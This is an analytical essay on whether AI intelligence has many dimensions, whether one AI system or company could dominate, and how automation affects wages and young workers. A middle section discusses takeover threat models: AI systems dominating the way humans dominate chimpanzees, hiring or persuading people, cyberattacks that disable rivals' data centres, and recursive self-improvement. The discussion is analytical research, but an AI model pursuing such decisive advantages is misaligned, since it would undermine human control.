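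The most obvious shared cause is scale. In *CogBattery*, the main factor correlated at about 0.8 with the logarithm of a model's parameter count. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that standard factor analysis was never meant for test-takers whose size predicts so much of their performance. He argues that the dominant factor it finds appears to be a stand-in for scale. When he used a statistical model that accounts for size separately, that factor disappeared, and the remaining capabilities predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than existing methods that rely on scale. But Ilić and Gignac found diminishing returns from extra parameters, so size can't be the whole explanation.

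Krakauer points out that models also learn from much of the same internet text, and that companies train them with known benchmarks in mind. Comparing older and newer models also raises the correlation between scores on different tests, since a model from 2025 beats one from 2019 on almost any test. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on different benchmarks, but says that a wide range of release dates raises such figures. Time doesn't fully explain the correlation, though, because Krakauer's factor still explained 77 per cent of the variation after he removed the trend over time.

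Some evidence supports the contingent world. Epoch AI found a second, barely significant factor after the main one, and named it "Claudiness" because Claude models scored highest on it. A high score reflects strength at long computer tasks combined with weakness at vision and perhaps mathematics. Anthropic's focus on programming agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI doesn't consider this strong evidence.

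In a deep world, one discovery could put a company ahead in everything, whereas in a contingent world it would have to pay for each ability separately. A smaller rival could then stay ahead in one field by spending its whole budget there, but the richest company could still lead in every field if it could afford them all. Separate dimensions would therefore protect its rivals only while money and chips remained fairly evenly spread.

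### Uneven leaders and short leads

So far no company leads on every measure. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 was among the leaders on a combined index but trailed Gemini 4 Carbon on a test of workplace automation. Agents can also be much better at one part of a job than another, as OpenAI's agents are in the company's own research. Many models have done well on graduate science questions, where most people can only guess, but poorly on abstract picture puzzles that most people solve easily.

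The overall lead has changed hands often. Epoch AI counts 17 models that held first place on its index between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. GPT-4 had led for 352 days before that, and no later model has led for 100.

These figures make the contest look more open than it was, because the lead sometimes passed between models from the same company. Of the six longest leads that Epoch AI lists, three ended when one OpenAI model replaced another. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and its o1 then led for 98, so the company was in front for more than six months. Many changes of leader were also within the margin of error. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, but each score had an uncertainty range of more than ten points.

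Release dates also reveal little about models that companies keep to themselves. A company that used its best model only for its own research could have a longer lead than public rankings showed. The rankings are good evidence that several companies can build models of similar overall ability, but weaker evidence that none has an advantage it could use against the others.

### Baseball players and chimpanzees

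The computer scientist Edward Felten, in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, replied to Kelly that superintelligence could exist even if all five of his claims were true. A superintelligent machine only has to outperform people, which doesn't require it to think like a person or improve without limit.

Felten's example is the centre fielder, who covers the middle of the outfield in baseball. The job takes many separate skills, including running, throwing and hitting with both accuracy and power. Every major-league centre fielder is better than Felten at all of them, so it makes sense to say that they are better centre fielders than he is. He expects machines to overtake people in more and more dimensions over time, with no single date on which they become more intelligent than people.

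One reader answered that nobody has a list of the skills intelligence requires and how to measure them, as everyone does for a centre fielder. A stronger reply is that people will probably stay ahead at something, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect. If a system had a 99 per cent chance of beating people on each of 1,000 abilities, and the chances were independent, it would beat them on all 1,000 only about once in 23,000 times. Real abilities rise together, so its odds would be better than that, but leading on everything would still be hard.

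This reply doesn't refute Felten's argument, because he offered his example as proof that leading in every dimension is possible, not that it is likely. Besides, a baseball team doesn't need players who are better than their opponents at everything. Felten may well be a better programmer than any centre fielder, but programming skill wouldn't help him play baseball.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that intelligence is not one quantity and that more of it doesn't always bring more power. But they see no reason for AI to reach its limits close to human ability. Animal intelligence has many dimensions too, and people are still far ahead of chimpanzees. Yudkowsky and Soares think a similar gap could open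 between AI and people.

The comparison with chimpanzees is good evidence that many dimensions don't prevent domination, because people control the forests where chimpanzees live even though chimpanzees are stronger and climb better. It is weaker evidence about what gives a species control, because one person alone in a rainforest would not rule the chimpanzees there. Human power came from language, large groups and knowledge built up over thousands of generations. This is only partly reassuring, because a developer can copy everything one AI system has learned to a million others in much less than a generation.

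A better answer is that chimpanzees didn't design people, test them or decide how many to make, and had no human allies. People have some of these advantages over AI, for as long as they use them. Whether AI systems keep one another in balance depends instead on the gap between the best system and the next best. Even if every leading system were as far above people as people are above chimpanzees, the systems might still check each other.

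### Do a few abilities decide who dominates?

If domination requires only a few abilities, a system could dominate while being ordinary at most things. The Spanish conquest of the Aztec capital in 1521 partly supports this. Hernán Cortés had steel, horses, guns and ships, but he knew far less than his opponents about the country, its languages and its politics. His narrow advantage was enough because interpreters and tens of thousands of Indigenous allies supplied much of what he lacked, while smallpox killed many of the defenders. An AI system could similarly hire or persuade people to do what it couldn't do itself.

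A large lead in one dimension does not always bring domination, however. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, the most destructive ever made, but it could not impose its will on the Soviet Union, which blockaded West Berlin in 1948 and tested its own bomb in 1949. The United States had few bombs at first, and using them would have been appalling and might have started another long war. Meanwhile, Soviet scientists kept working on their own.

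An ability seems to be decisive only if whoever has it can stop rivals from responding or catching up. By that standard, the usual candidates differ a great deal:

- **Breaking into computers** could be decisive if an attacker disabled its rivals' data centres before they noticed. Otherwise, rivals a few months behind may be able to find and repair the same flaws with their own systems.
- **Persuasion** works more slowly and in public. AI's advantage over expert debaters came from speed and volume, which a competitor can buy.
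- **AI research** could widen a lead by itself through recursive self-improvement, so it has the best claim to be decisive, provided that the gains compound and don't leak to other companies.
- **Strategy** is hard to judge because nobody can run the same war or election many times to see which plan was best. It also helps only someone with resources to direct.

So a lead in a few abilities could be enough for one system to dominate, but only in favourable conditions. Kelly's argument does not rule out domination under those conditions, because a system that was best at AI research and cyberattack could dominate even if its rivals were better on every other dimension.

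### More chips, more copies, more time

More computing power can make up for lower ability. Suppose one system has a 20 per cent chance of finding a particular software flaw on each attempt, and a weaker one has a 5 per cent chance. If the stronger system has enough chips for 10 attempts, it has about an 89 per cent chance of finding the flaw. If the weaker one has enough for 100 attempts, its chance is over 99 per cent, so it is more likely to succeed despite its lower test score.

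Using many copies of a weaker system works when success is easy to recognise and failure does little harm. It fails when the weaker system has no chance of succeeding, and it works less well when every copy makes the same mistakes, as copies of one model often will. It is no use for decisions that allow only one attempt, such as whether to start a war. Extra copies therefore help most in programming, mathematics and cyberattack, and least where a plan depends on how people will react.

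A company with enough chips can also use copies to run many specialists at once, with one negotiating with suppliers while others write software, watch for attacks and design experiments. A rival whose single model beats each of these specialists on a test would still be at a disadvantage if it could afford to run only a few copies. Anyone assessing whether a company could dominate would have to combine the ability of its models with the number of copies it can run, and benchmark tables cover only ability.

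Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models of late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of each other on their scale, while the best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year. At that rate, 0.2 units is a little over four months of progress. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have lagged the best closed ones by four months on average.

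How much a four-month lead matters can depend on what the leader does with it. Four months is too short to build a chip factory, but long enough to break into thousands of badly defended networks. The speed of progress also matters, because if capability improves twice as fast, a rival that stays four months behind faces twice as large a gap in ability. The balance between companies could therefore weaken even if the lead stays the same in months.

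### How much of the argument survives

The first of the five steps in the argument from many dimensions to balanced integration is well supported. No single number captures everything a system can do, and even measures built to be general depend on someone's choice of how to weight different abilities. The evidence for a trade-off between abilities is much weaker. Models with more parameters and training have mostly improved at many things together, and the no-free-lunch theorem gives no grounds to expect that to stop. No system is currently best at everything, but that depends on what companies choose to work on and how much they can spend.

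Even if intelligence has many dimensions, it doesn't follow that no system will dominate. A company could dominate with a few abilities if it had enough chips to use them on a large scale and enough time before others responded. A strong general factor doesn't make domination likely either, because rivals can improve together and stay close in ability. Close competition and widely spread computing power protect against domination, and both could change within a few years even if the number of dimensions stayed the same.

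One company leading in AI research and cyberattack at the same time, with far more chips than its nearest rival and a lead that grew from one release to the next, would be a better warning sign of domination than the top place on an index. If such leads kept appearing and then closing within months, that would be much stronger evidence that many systems hold one another in check than any argument about the nature of intelligence.

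## Does human work keep its value when machines can do most tasks?

Even if rival AI companies kept one another in check, people could still lose the influence that comes from being needed at work. Economists disagree about whether this would happen, mostly over the last tasks that machines learn to do. People could earn more than ever after machines take over 90 per cent of all tasks, but their work could then become almost worthless once machines can also do the other 10 per cent.

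### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation usually divide production into tasks rather than jobs. A house survey, for example, includes inspecting the roof, looking up planning records, estimating repair costs and writing a report. People can do all of these tasks, and machines can do some of them. When both can do a task, the firm uses whichever is cheaper.

Automating a task affects wages in two opposite ways. The displacement effect lowers them, because the people who used to do the task now compete for the remaining tasks. The productivity effect raises them, because doing the task more cheaply increases total output, which increases demand for the tasks that still need people.

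Innovation can also create new tasks for displaced workers. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, doubt that these tasks are really new. Prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI models, is a new job, but it consists of deciding what you want, writing it down, reading the answer and judging whether it is good enough, all of which people did long before the models existed. If machines can already do these things, the new job won't protect workers from being replaced.

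Korinek and Suh combine the tasks with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = A × [Φ^(1/σ) × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−Φ)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

- **Y** is total output.
- **A** is general productivity, which raises the output of people and machines alike.
- **Φ** is the share of tasks that machines can do, from 0 to 1.
- **K** is the amount of capital, including computers and robots. One unit does as much of an automated task as one unit of labour.
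- **L** is the amount of labour.
- **σ** is the elasticity of substitution, here between tasks. At zero the economy needs them in fixed proportions. Korinek and Suh assume that σ is below 1, so every task is essential.

The formula applies while labour is scarce, that is, when K/L is greater than Φ/(1−Φ). Below that ratio, there are more people than the human-only tasks need, so some of them do tasks that machines can also do. A person then earns no more than a unit of capital does, and output is A × (K + L).

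### A fivefold limit that disappears

Suppose a house survey takes ten hours, two for inspecting the house and eight for everything else. If software does the eight hours of other work instantly, a surveyor can finish five surveys in the time that one used to take. Better software can't raise that number, because the inspections already fill all ten hours.

Inspections now limit how many surveys a surveyor can complete. If buyers still pay £500 for a survey and the software costs almost nothing, she can bring in £2,500 from five surveys in ten hours. Competition might give buyers much of this gain through lower prices. But if every job changed in the same way, wages could buy up to five times as much.

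If a robot then learns to inspect houses for £10, nobody will pay a surveyor more than that for an inspection, so ten hours of her work bring in at most £50. The firm can do as many surveys as it likes by buying more robots. Automating the first 80 per cent of the job made her time five times as valuable, but automating the last 20 per cent cuts its value to a tenth of the original.

The limit is exactly fivefold only when σ is zero, with one inspection for every survey. Otherwise, people can use more of the cheap tasks and fewer of the scarce ones. In Korinek and Suh's model, the limit is 5^(1/(1−σ)), which is about 10 if σ is 0.3 and 25 if it is 0.5. But at full automation the wage falls to A whatever σ is, the same wage workers earn in the model before machines can do any tasks.

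Wages can collapse before machines can do everything. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, the economy has ten times as much capital as labour and σ is 0.2. Output grows throughout, but wages peak at nearly seven times their starting level when machines can do a little over 80 per cent of tasks. When machines can do 91 per cent, wages are back where they began because too many people are competing for the few tasks left.

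### A race between automation and investment

That example keeps the amount of capital fixed. In reality, automation makes investment more profitable, and more machines raise the value of whatever machines can't do. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation, which lowers wages, and investment, which raises them.

Tasks can be ranked by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. If some human tasks are always too complex for machines, people may never run out of work that pays well. If the human brain limits how complex human tasks can be, growing computing power will eventually enable machines to do all of them.

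In the business-as-usual scenario, machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, and output and wages both grow by about 2 per cent a year. In two other scenarios, machines learn every task, within 20 years in one and within five in the other. Wages collapse before the process is complete, after about three years in the faster scenario, while output eventually grows by 18 per cent a year. In the last scenario, a burst of automation is followed by slow progress on the remaining difficult tasks. Wages collapse early, but by about the ninth year there are enough machines to make labour scarce again, and wages start to recover.

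The speed of automation affects wages even if machines never learn to do every task. With the paper's illustrative numbers, wages keep growing in the long run as long as machines take over less than 18 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. Faster automation speeds up wage growth until the rate reaches 9 per cent, then slows it. Between 9 and 18 per cent, output grows faster than wages, so the labour share of income falls towards zero even though wages keep rising. (In the paper's proposition the share rises towards one, which appears to be a slip, since it contradicts the growth rates given there.)

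Two extensions of the model have opposite effects on wages. If land, minerals and other resources in fixed supply earn 10 per cent of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and labour stops being scarce after about 25. If AI also automates research, productivity (A) rises quickly, and wages rise with it even when people have no advantage left over machines. Korinek and Suh expect both effects to occur but don't combine them, so the model doesn't show which would be stronger.

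### Machines already do most tasks

Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that the share of tasks done by machines in the United States rose from 33 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023. Over the same period, capital's share of income in private business rose only from 35 to 42 per cent. If this is right, machines took over most tasks while the owners of capital still received less than half of that income.

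Jones and Tonetti attribute this to "weak links", tasks that hold back total output however well the other tasks are done. They set σ at 0.3, partly because studies of how easily capital replaces labour nearly always find values below 1. Computers are further evidence, since firms use vastly more computing power than in 2000, but its price has fallen so far that the share of income going to computers has dropped from about 4.3 to 3 per cent. The figures for automated tasks are much less reliable. Jones and Tonetti got them by asking ChatGPT's research tool, and call this a "heroic measurement".

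One estimate is that infinitely productive machines for all the cognitive work people now do, which accounts for about a third of GDP, would raise output by less than a fifth. One reason the gain seems so small is that the calculation leaves the displaced workers idle. If those workers, about half the workforce, moved into the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the same formula would give a gain of nearly 50 per cent, which is still far from an explosion in output.

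Jones and Tonetti consider three long-run possibilities. If people must always do a few essential tasks, the economy ends up spending nearly everything on those tasks, and labour's share of income approaches 100 per cent. If the human tasks shrink towards nothing but never quite disappear, labour's share stays a little under two thirds. If machines eventually do everything, labour's share falls to zero and growth explodes. When they assume machines improve at their historical pace across private business, growth looks the same in all three cases for the next 75 years. When they assume all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040.

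According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026), economists forecast much less growth than AI researchers do mainly because of weak links. The blogger Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040 because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow. Their historical evidence can't refute him, since no machine in the period it covers could do nearly everything a person can. Slow growth wouldn't guarantee safety. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) warns that weak links may speed up the risks of AI, because an attacker who breaks one link, such as the financial system, can do enormous damage.

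### Work that machines leave to people

Doing work that machines don't do doesn't guarantee people good pay. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) considers a world in which computers can do all economically valuable work. He separates bottlenecks, which growth depends on, from supplementary work, which it doesn't. In that world, the economy automates every bottleneck but may leave some supplementary work to people. According to Fortune (2026), he thinks most of what people do for a living isn't important enough to be worth replacing.

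Restrepo's model looks like the weak-link argument, since people keep some tasks in both, but the effect on pay is very different. Jones and Tonetti's remaining workers do something the economy can't do without, whereas in Restrepo's model output barely depends on the remaining workers, so they have no more leverage than the computers that could replace them. Their wages approach the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. If replacing a bookkeeper took computing power that could earn £30,000 a year elsewhere, her pay would settle at about £30,000. If a better algorithm cut the computing power needed by nine tenths, her pay would fall to £3,000. Total output keeps growing with the supply of computers, so labour's share of income goes to zero even if nobody's pay falls.

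In their *Discussion* of the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) summarise the result as growth that no longer depends on human labour. The result describes the long run, when computing power is already abundant, so it is a poor guide to wages in the 2030s if chips are still scarce.

### A small effect over ten years

Daron Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) estimates how much AI will raise productivity within a decade. It multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on each. For example, if AI affected tasks worth 5 per cent of GDP and made them 13 per cent cheaper, productivity would rise by 0.65 per cent. Acemoglu's own estimate is at most 0.66 per cent over ten years, which leaves very little room for average wages to rise or fall.

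The method is sensible for small changes, but the accuracy of its answer depends on the two numbers that go into it. Jones and Tonetti report that two other economists, Aghion and Bunel, questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and got 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his estimate. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that he leaves out the most important channels, such as AI's effect on research. Acemoglu's estimate is a reasonable forecast if AI remains a tool that makes some office tasks cheaper. It can't show what would happen if AI learned to do most tasks, because it assumes that AI affects only a limited range of them.

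The table compares the models. For Jones and Tonetti and for Acemoglu, the entries on wages are inferences from their results for output.

| Model | What drives the result | Wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh, business as usual | Slow automation that never finishes | Rise by about 2% a year | Settles above zero |
| Korinek and Suh, full automation in 5 or 20 years | Machines learn every task | Collapse, then level off | Goes to zero |
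| Korinek and Suh, burst of automation | Fast automation, then a long tail of hard tasks | Collapse, then recover | Falls, then settles above zero |
| Jones and Tonetti, some tasks always human | Essential work that machines never learn | Rise, in the end by about 0.5% a year | Goes to 100% |
| Jones and Tonetti, human tasks shrink but never vanish | Weak links that disappear very slowly | Rise with output per person | Stays a little under two thirds |
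| Jones and Tonetti, full automation | No weak links left | Could rise or fall | Goes to zero |
| Restrepo | Abundant computers that can do all valuable work | Level off at the cost of equivalent computing power | Goes to zero |
| Acemoglu | Small savings on a limited set of tasks | Change little in ten years | Stays far from zero |

### American pay and jobs in 2026

Labour's share of output in the United States is at its lowest since records began in 1947. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put it at 52.8 per cent of nonfarm business output in the second quarter. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports a preliminary 53.0 per cent for the third quarter. The bureau again called this a record low, so it must have revised the second-quarter figure upwards. UA.News' *Labor’s share of US output falls to record 52.8%* (2026) puts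 the average for the decade so far at about 55.6 per cent.

Pay has lagged behind output. In the year to the second quarter, output per hour rose by 2.2 per cent while hourly compensation, adjusted for consumer prices, fell by 0.1 per cent. In the year to the third quarter, output per hour rose by 2.1 per cent and real compensation by 1.0 per cent.

Hiring has slowed too. UA.News reports 584,000 new jobs in 2025, down from 2 million in 2024, and an unemployment rate of 4.2 per cent in September 2026. Employers had about 7.5 million vacancies that month, and layoffs had barely changed.

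Each of these figures is consistent with worries about AI but has other plausible causes. Labour's share has been falling for decades, and Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) cites weaker unions and the movement of factory jobs abroad. Hourly pay in dollars rose in the second quarter, but prices rose faster, so real pay fell. Hiring Lab (2026) sees recent productivity growth partly as a recovery from the slump that followed the hiring surge of 2022. Job growth also depends on how many people are available to work, and by one estimate the number of foreign-born workers has fallen by at least 1.1 million since January 2025.

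Revisions are another reason for caution, because they may erase a change of half a percentage point within months. Talking Points Memo's *U.S. Workers Are Getting Record-Low Compensation Based on Their Productivity* put labour's share at 54.1 per cent in the first quarter, a record low only because the bureau had revised an even lower figure from January upward. Later releases also cut the first-quarter figure, to between 53.6 and 53.7 per cent.

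Even perfect data couldn't yet show which model is right, because the models make similar predictions for an economy in which only about a fifth of firms use AI. A slight fall in labour's share of income and a few years of weak wages are both compatible with business as usual. Wages rise at first even in the scenario that leads to full automation in 20 years. The models differ sharply only when machines can do nearly everything, and no country has data on that situation.

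### Would people still pay for people?

People may want some work done by a person even when a machine does it better. A patient with dementia may want company as well as safety, and a defendant may want a judge who can be ashamed of a bad decision. Sports audiences pay to see human effort. Korinek and Suh call work that society reserves for people "nostalgic jobs", and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. In their model, if there are enough of these jobs, labour stays scarce and wages keep growing even when machines could do everything.

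Chess suggests that human work can keep its value after machines surpass it. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and people still follow human tournaments and know the leading players by name. But chess supports very few professionals, and many jobs that involved contact with customers have fared worse. Lift operators and travel agents were common until machines could do their work, and most customers turned out to care more about getting where they were going than about dealing with a person. People who say they prefer human service may still choose the machine when it is cheaper or has no queue.

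The person who wants human service often isn't the one who pays for it. A nursing-home resident may prefer a human carer, while the insurer or local council prefers a robot at a quarter of the cost. Korinek and Suh add that human judges may become hard to justify if AI judges are demonstrably fairer, and that robots may become hard to tell from people.

A preference for human service protects wages more when buyers spend a larger share of their income on it. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and pays 60 to workers. AI then raises output to 1,000 and leaves human service as the only work. If buyers spend a fifth of their income on it, workers receive 200. Their average pay has more than tripled, although their share of output has fallen from 60 to 20 per cent. If buyers spend only 2 per cent, workers receive 20, and their average pay has fallen by two thirds. In both cases, most of the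 money spent on human service comes from people who own machines or receive state payments.

A government could also reserve jobs for people by law. In a simulation by Korinek and Suh, a government that wants wages to grow as fast as possible lets automation run freely for about 14 years of the 20-year scenario, then slows it down. Wages keep growing instead of collapsing. The country gives up little output at first but eventually almost all it could have had, so each year voters would be more tempted to drop the policy.

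### Telling replacement from ordinary automation

A fall in labour's share of national income is a poor sign that machines are replacing workers in general, because wages can rise while the share falls. A collapse of pay in one occupation doesn't show general replacement either. British handloom weavers' pay collapsed during the Industrial Revolution even though average earnings rose. Economic growth would be a useful sign only if it sped up enormously, and by then it would be late to respond.

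A better test is how wages change as AI gets cheaper. In ordinary automation, cheaper AI makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. If software takes over report-writing, pay for inspecting houses should rise, and so should the pay of office workers who retrain as inspectors. In general replacement, the cost of AI limits what anyone will pay a person, and that limit falls as AI gets cheaper. Wages would then fall in most occupations at once, including those that firms had not yet automated, because displaced workers would crowd into them.

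Economists would have to watch wages for several years, since wages also collapse at first in Korinek and Suh's burst scenario, before investment catches up. New occupations might give an earlier answer. Displaced workers can move into new kinds of work if firms create them and still need people for them ten years later, but not if AI takes over each new occupation within a year or two, before many people have trained for it.

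## Who gains from integration and who is harmed

Average wages can rise for years while some people are badly harmed, as Britain's handloom weavers were. So far, the people most likely to be harmed by AI are those looking for a first job. They have little experience and would usually begin with routine tasks that a language model can do. Economists disagree about whether AI is causing their difficulties.

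### Young workers in exposed jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for many American employers. They followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how susceptible their tasks are to language models and divided them into five groups.

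Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. This left young people's employment in the exposed jobs 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15 per cent lower in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so total employment still grew by about 6 per cent.

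Firms reduced the number of young workers in jobs exposed to AI by hiring fewer of them, without dismissing more people. Young workers left or lost these jobs less often than before. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly have AI do tasks for them, according to Anthropic's classification of conversations with its Claude models. Employment was flat or rising where people mostly use AI to support their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at reproducing textbook knowledge, which is much of what a new graduate offers, than what people learn through years of practice.

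At firms that could be followed from 2018, young people's employment grew 17.9 percentage points less in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed, comparing the top and bottom fifths. This gap shrinks after accounting for other differences between occupations. Accounting for remote work reduces it to 15.2 points, and accounting for the share of workers with degrees reduces it to 9.1. Accounting for both, along with exposure to interest rates, reduces it to 8.0 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that last estimate runs from 19 points less growth in the most exposed occupations to 3 points more, so the data are compatible with both the original gap and no gap.

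The effect of education is hard to interpret. Exposed jobs are more likely to require a degree, so anything else that hurt graduates after 2022 would look like an effect of AI. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn at college, accounting for education also removes part of AI's own effect. Young workers in exposed occupations that don't require a degree have fallen behind in a similar way, which gives some support to the second reading.

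Caution is also warranted because exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic, and because the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary by the same economists, locates most of that discrepancy in education, health care and public administration. The economists describe their findings as patterns and do not claim to have measured what AI caused.

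### Is remote work to blame?

A new employee learns less from colleagues she seldom meets, and a manager who works from home finds it harder to supervise her. A firm with many remote staff may therefore prefer to hire someone who already knows the job. Lambert and Schindler point out in *The Broken Ladder* (2026) that the jobs people can do from home are largely the same jobs that AI can help with. Rankings of occupations on these two measures have a correlation of 0.77, so a study that looks only at AI may attribute the effect of remote work to AI.

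Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they analysed exposure to AI and exposure to remote work separately, each predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. The fall was about 5 percentage points for a difference in exposure of two standard deviations, which for remote work is the gap between a construction carpenter and a financial analyst. When they analysed both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

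Peter Cappelli, a management professor, told Fortune (2026) that the paper offers "only very indirect measures of remote work". That is a fair criticism of the main results, which rely on what people in each occupation could do from home. But Lambert and Schindler also compared similar firms by whether they had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022, and those that had went on to hire relatively fewer juniors.

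*Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (2026), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's blog Liberty Street Economics, attributes 64 per cent of the recent rise in young graduates' unemployment to remote work. According to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI* (2026), the economist Joshua Mask found that new workers in occupations suited to remote work earn less than those in other occupations, but found no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI.

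When Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for remote work using Lambert and Schindler's own measure, the gap they had found shrank by only about 15 per cent. One reason may be that Lambert and Schindler study the balance between juniors and seniors among new hires up to 2025, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues count all young employees up to the middle of 2026. Remote work probably explains part of young people's difficulties, but it is a less natural explanation for a gap still widening six years after offices first emptied. Lambert and Schindler don't rule out strong effects of AI on the labour market.

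### Graduates, and young workers in other countries

Unemployment among recent US college graduates did not jump in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, which suggests that AI is not shutting graduates out of work altogether. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examined Americans aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree in June, July and August, when their unemployment rate is usually nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. The rate also did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't searching for one added nearly two points to the rate but didn't change the conclusion.

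This is consistent with the payroll data. A graduate who hoped to become a programmer and works in a shop is employed, but she has missed the training a first programming job would have given her.

Evidence from other countries is mixed too. Bertheau (2026) reports in *Après ChatGPT, moins d'embauches pour les juniors, quels risques pour l'avenir ?* that permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 in France have fallen since late 2022 by 28.3 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5 per cent in the least exposed. In Canada, youth hiring fell more in the less exposed jobs. According to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, Statistics Canada found that the monthly hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4 to 3.3 per cent in jobs with low exposure, but from 3.2 to 3 per cent in jobs that AI is more likely to replace. The Bank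 of Canada found that unemployed people have had more trouble getting work in highly exposed occupations, but it dates the change from 2019, three years before ChatGPT.

The most detailed evidence on people who use AI comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations to monthly official records. Their related paper *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* rules out effects larger than 2 per cent on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT appeared, even in early-career jobs. But the records end in December 2024, before most of today's AI agents existed.

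Whether junior hiring recovers depends partly on why it fell. Lambert and Schindler see their explanation as grounds for optimism, because managers can learn to train people remotely. If AI is the cause, firms may have no commercial reason to resume hiring juniors, even though in 2040 they will need experienced staff who would have started in 2026.

### Does AI favour weaker or stronger workers?

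Many experiments suggest that, among people with jobs, AI helps weaker performers most. Gains are large in work whose output is easy to measure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, reports gains of 14 to 15 per cent in customer support, 26 per cent in software development and 50 per cent in marketing.

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, tested whether AI also narrows the productivity gap between people with different amounts of schooling. They recruited 1,174 people in Argentina, aged 25 to 45, some of whom had gone no further than secondary school. All participants worked on the same business problem and could earn money for doing it well, but only a randomly chosen group could use an AI assistant. The assistant narrowed the gap but did not close it. In a follow-up exercise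 without AI, the better-educated group still did better, so the assistant had compensated for a difference in skill without removing it.

Such experiments may mislead because they test AI at one moment. Benzell and Myers (2026), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, use a model to show that inequality often falls and then rises as the technology improves. Suppose Omar scores 8 for writing reports and 3 for dealing with clients, while Lucy scores 4 and 5. Adding the scores, he produces 11 and she produces 9. An AI tool that writes reports at level 6 is no use to Omar, but it raises Lucy to 11, and the gap disappears. A better tool that writes at level 10 takes over the reports for both of them. Omar now produces 13 and Lucy 15, so the gap is as large as before but in her favour. Researchers who tested only the first tool would have concluded that AI makes workers more equal.

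Equal performance doesn't guarantee equal pay either. In *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, Lichtinger raises this doubt about the experiments. If AI lets a trainee do a specialist's work, the trainee's pay may go up, the specialist's may go down, or the firm may keep the difference. In Chen and Meng's model in *When AI Levels the Playing Field* (2026), AI makes people's skills more alike, while value moves to assets that complement AI and that few people own. These might include customer data or a trusted brand.

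Predictions for whole economies depend on which of these effects is stronger. Carpena and Galle (2026), in *Will AI Make Workers Better Off?*, find that poorer groups gain more on average from generative AI than richer ones, unlike in earlier periods of technical change. Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025), in the International Monetary Fund working paper *AI Adoption and Inequality*, treat the optimistic and pessimistic accounts as describing different ways that AI affects inequality. AI may narrow the wage gap by disrupting well-paid jobs, but well-paid people also tend to own more capital. A lawyer whose fees fall may make up the loss through gains on her shares, while her secretary probably owns few shares or none. In the United States, the top tenth of households hold 59 per cent of wealth and the bottom half hold less than 3 per cent.

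### Who keeps the money

When a law firm pays an AI company to check a contract, part of the fee goes to the data centre that runs the model, part of that to the company that designed the chips, and part of that to the factory that made them. The far end of this chain has the fewest companies. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. Nvidia designs most of the chips used for AI, and in July 2025 it became the first public company worth $4 trillion.

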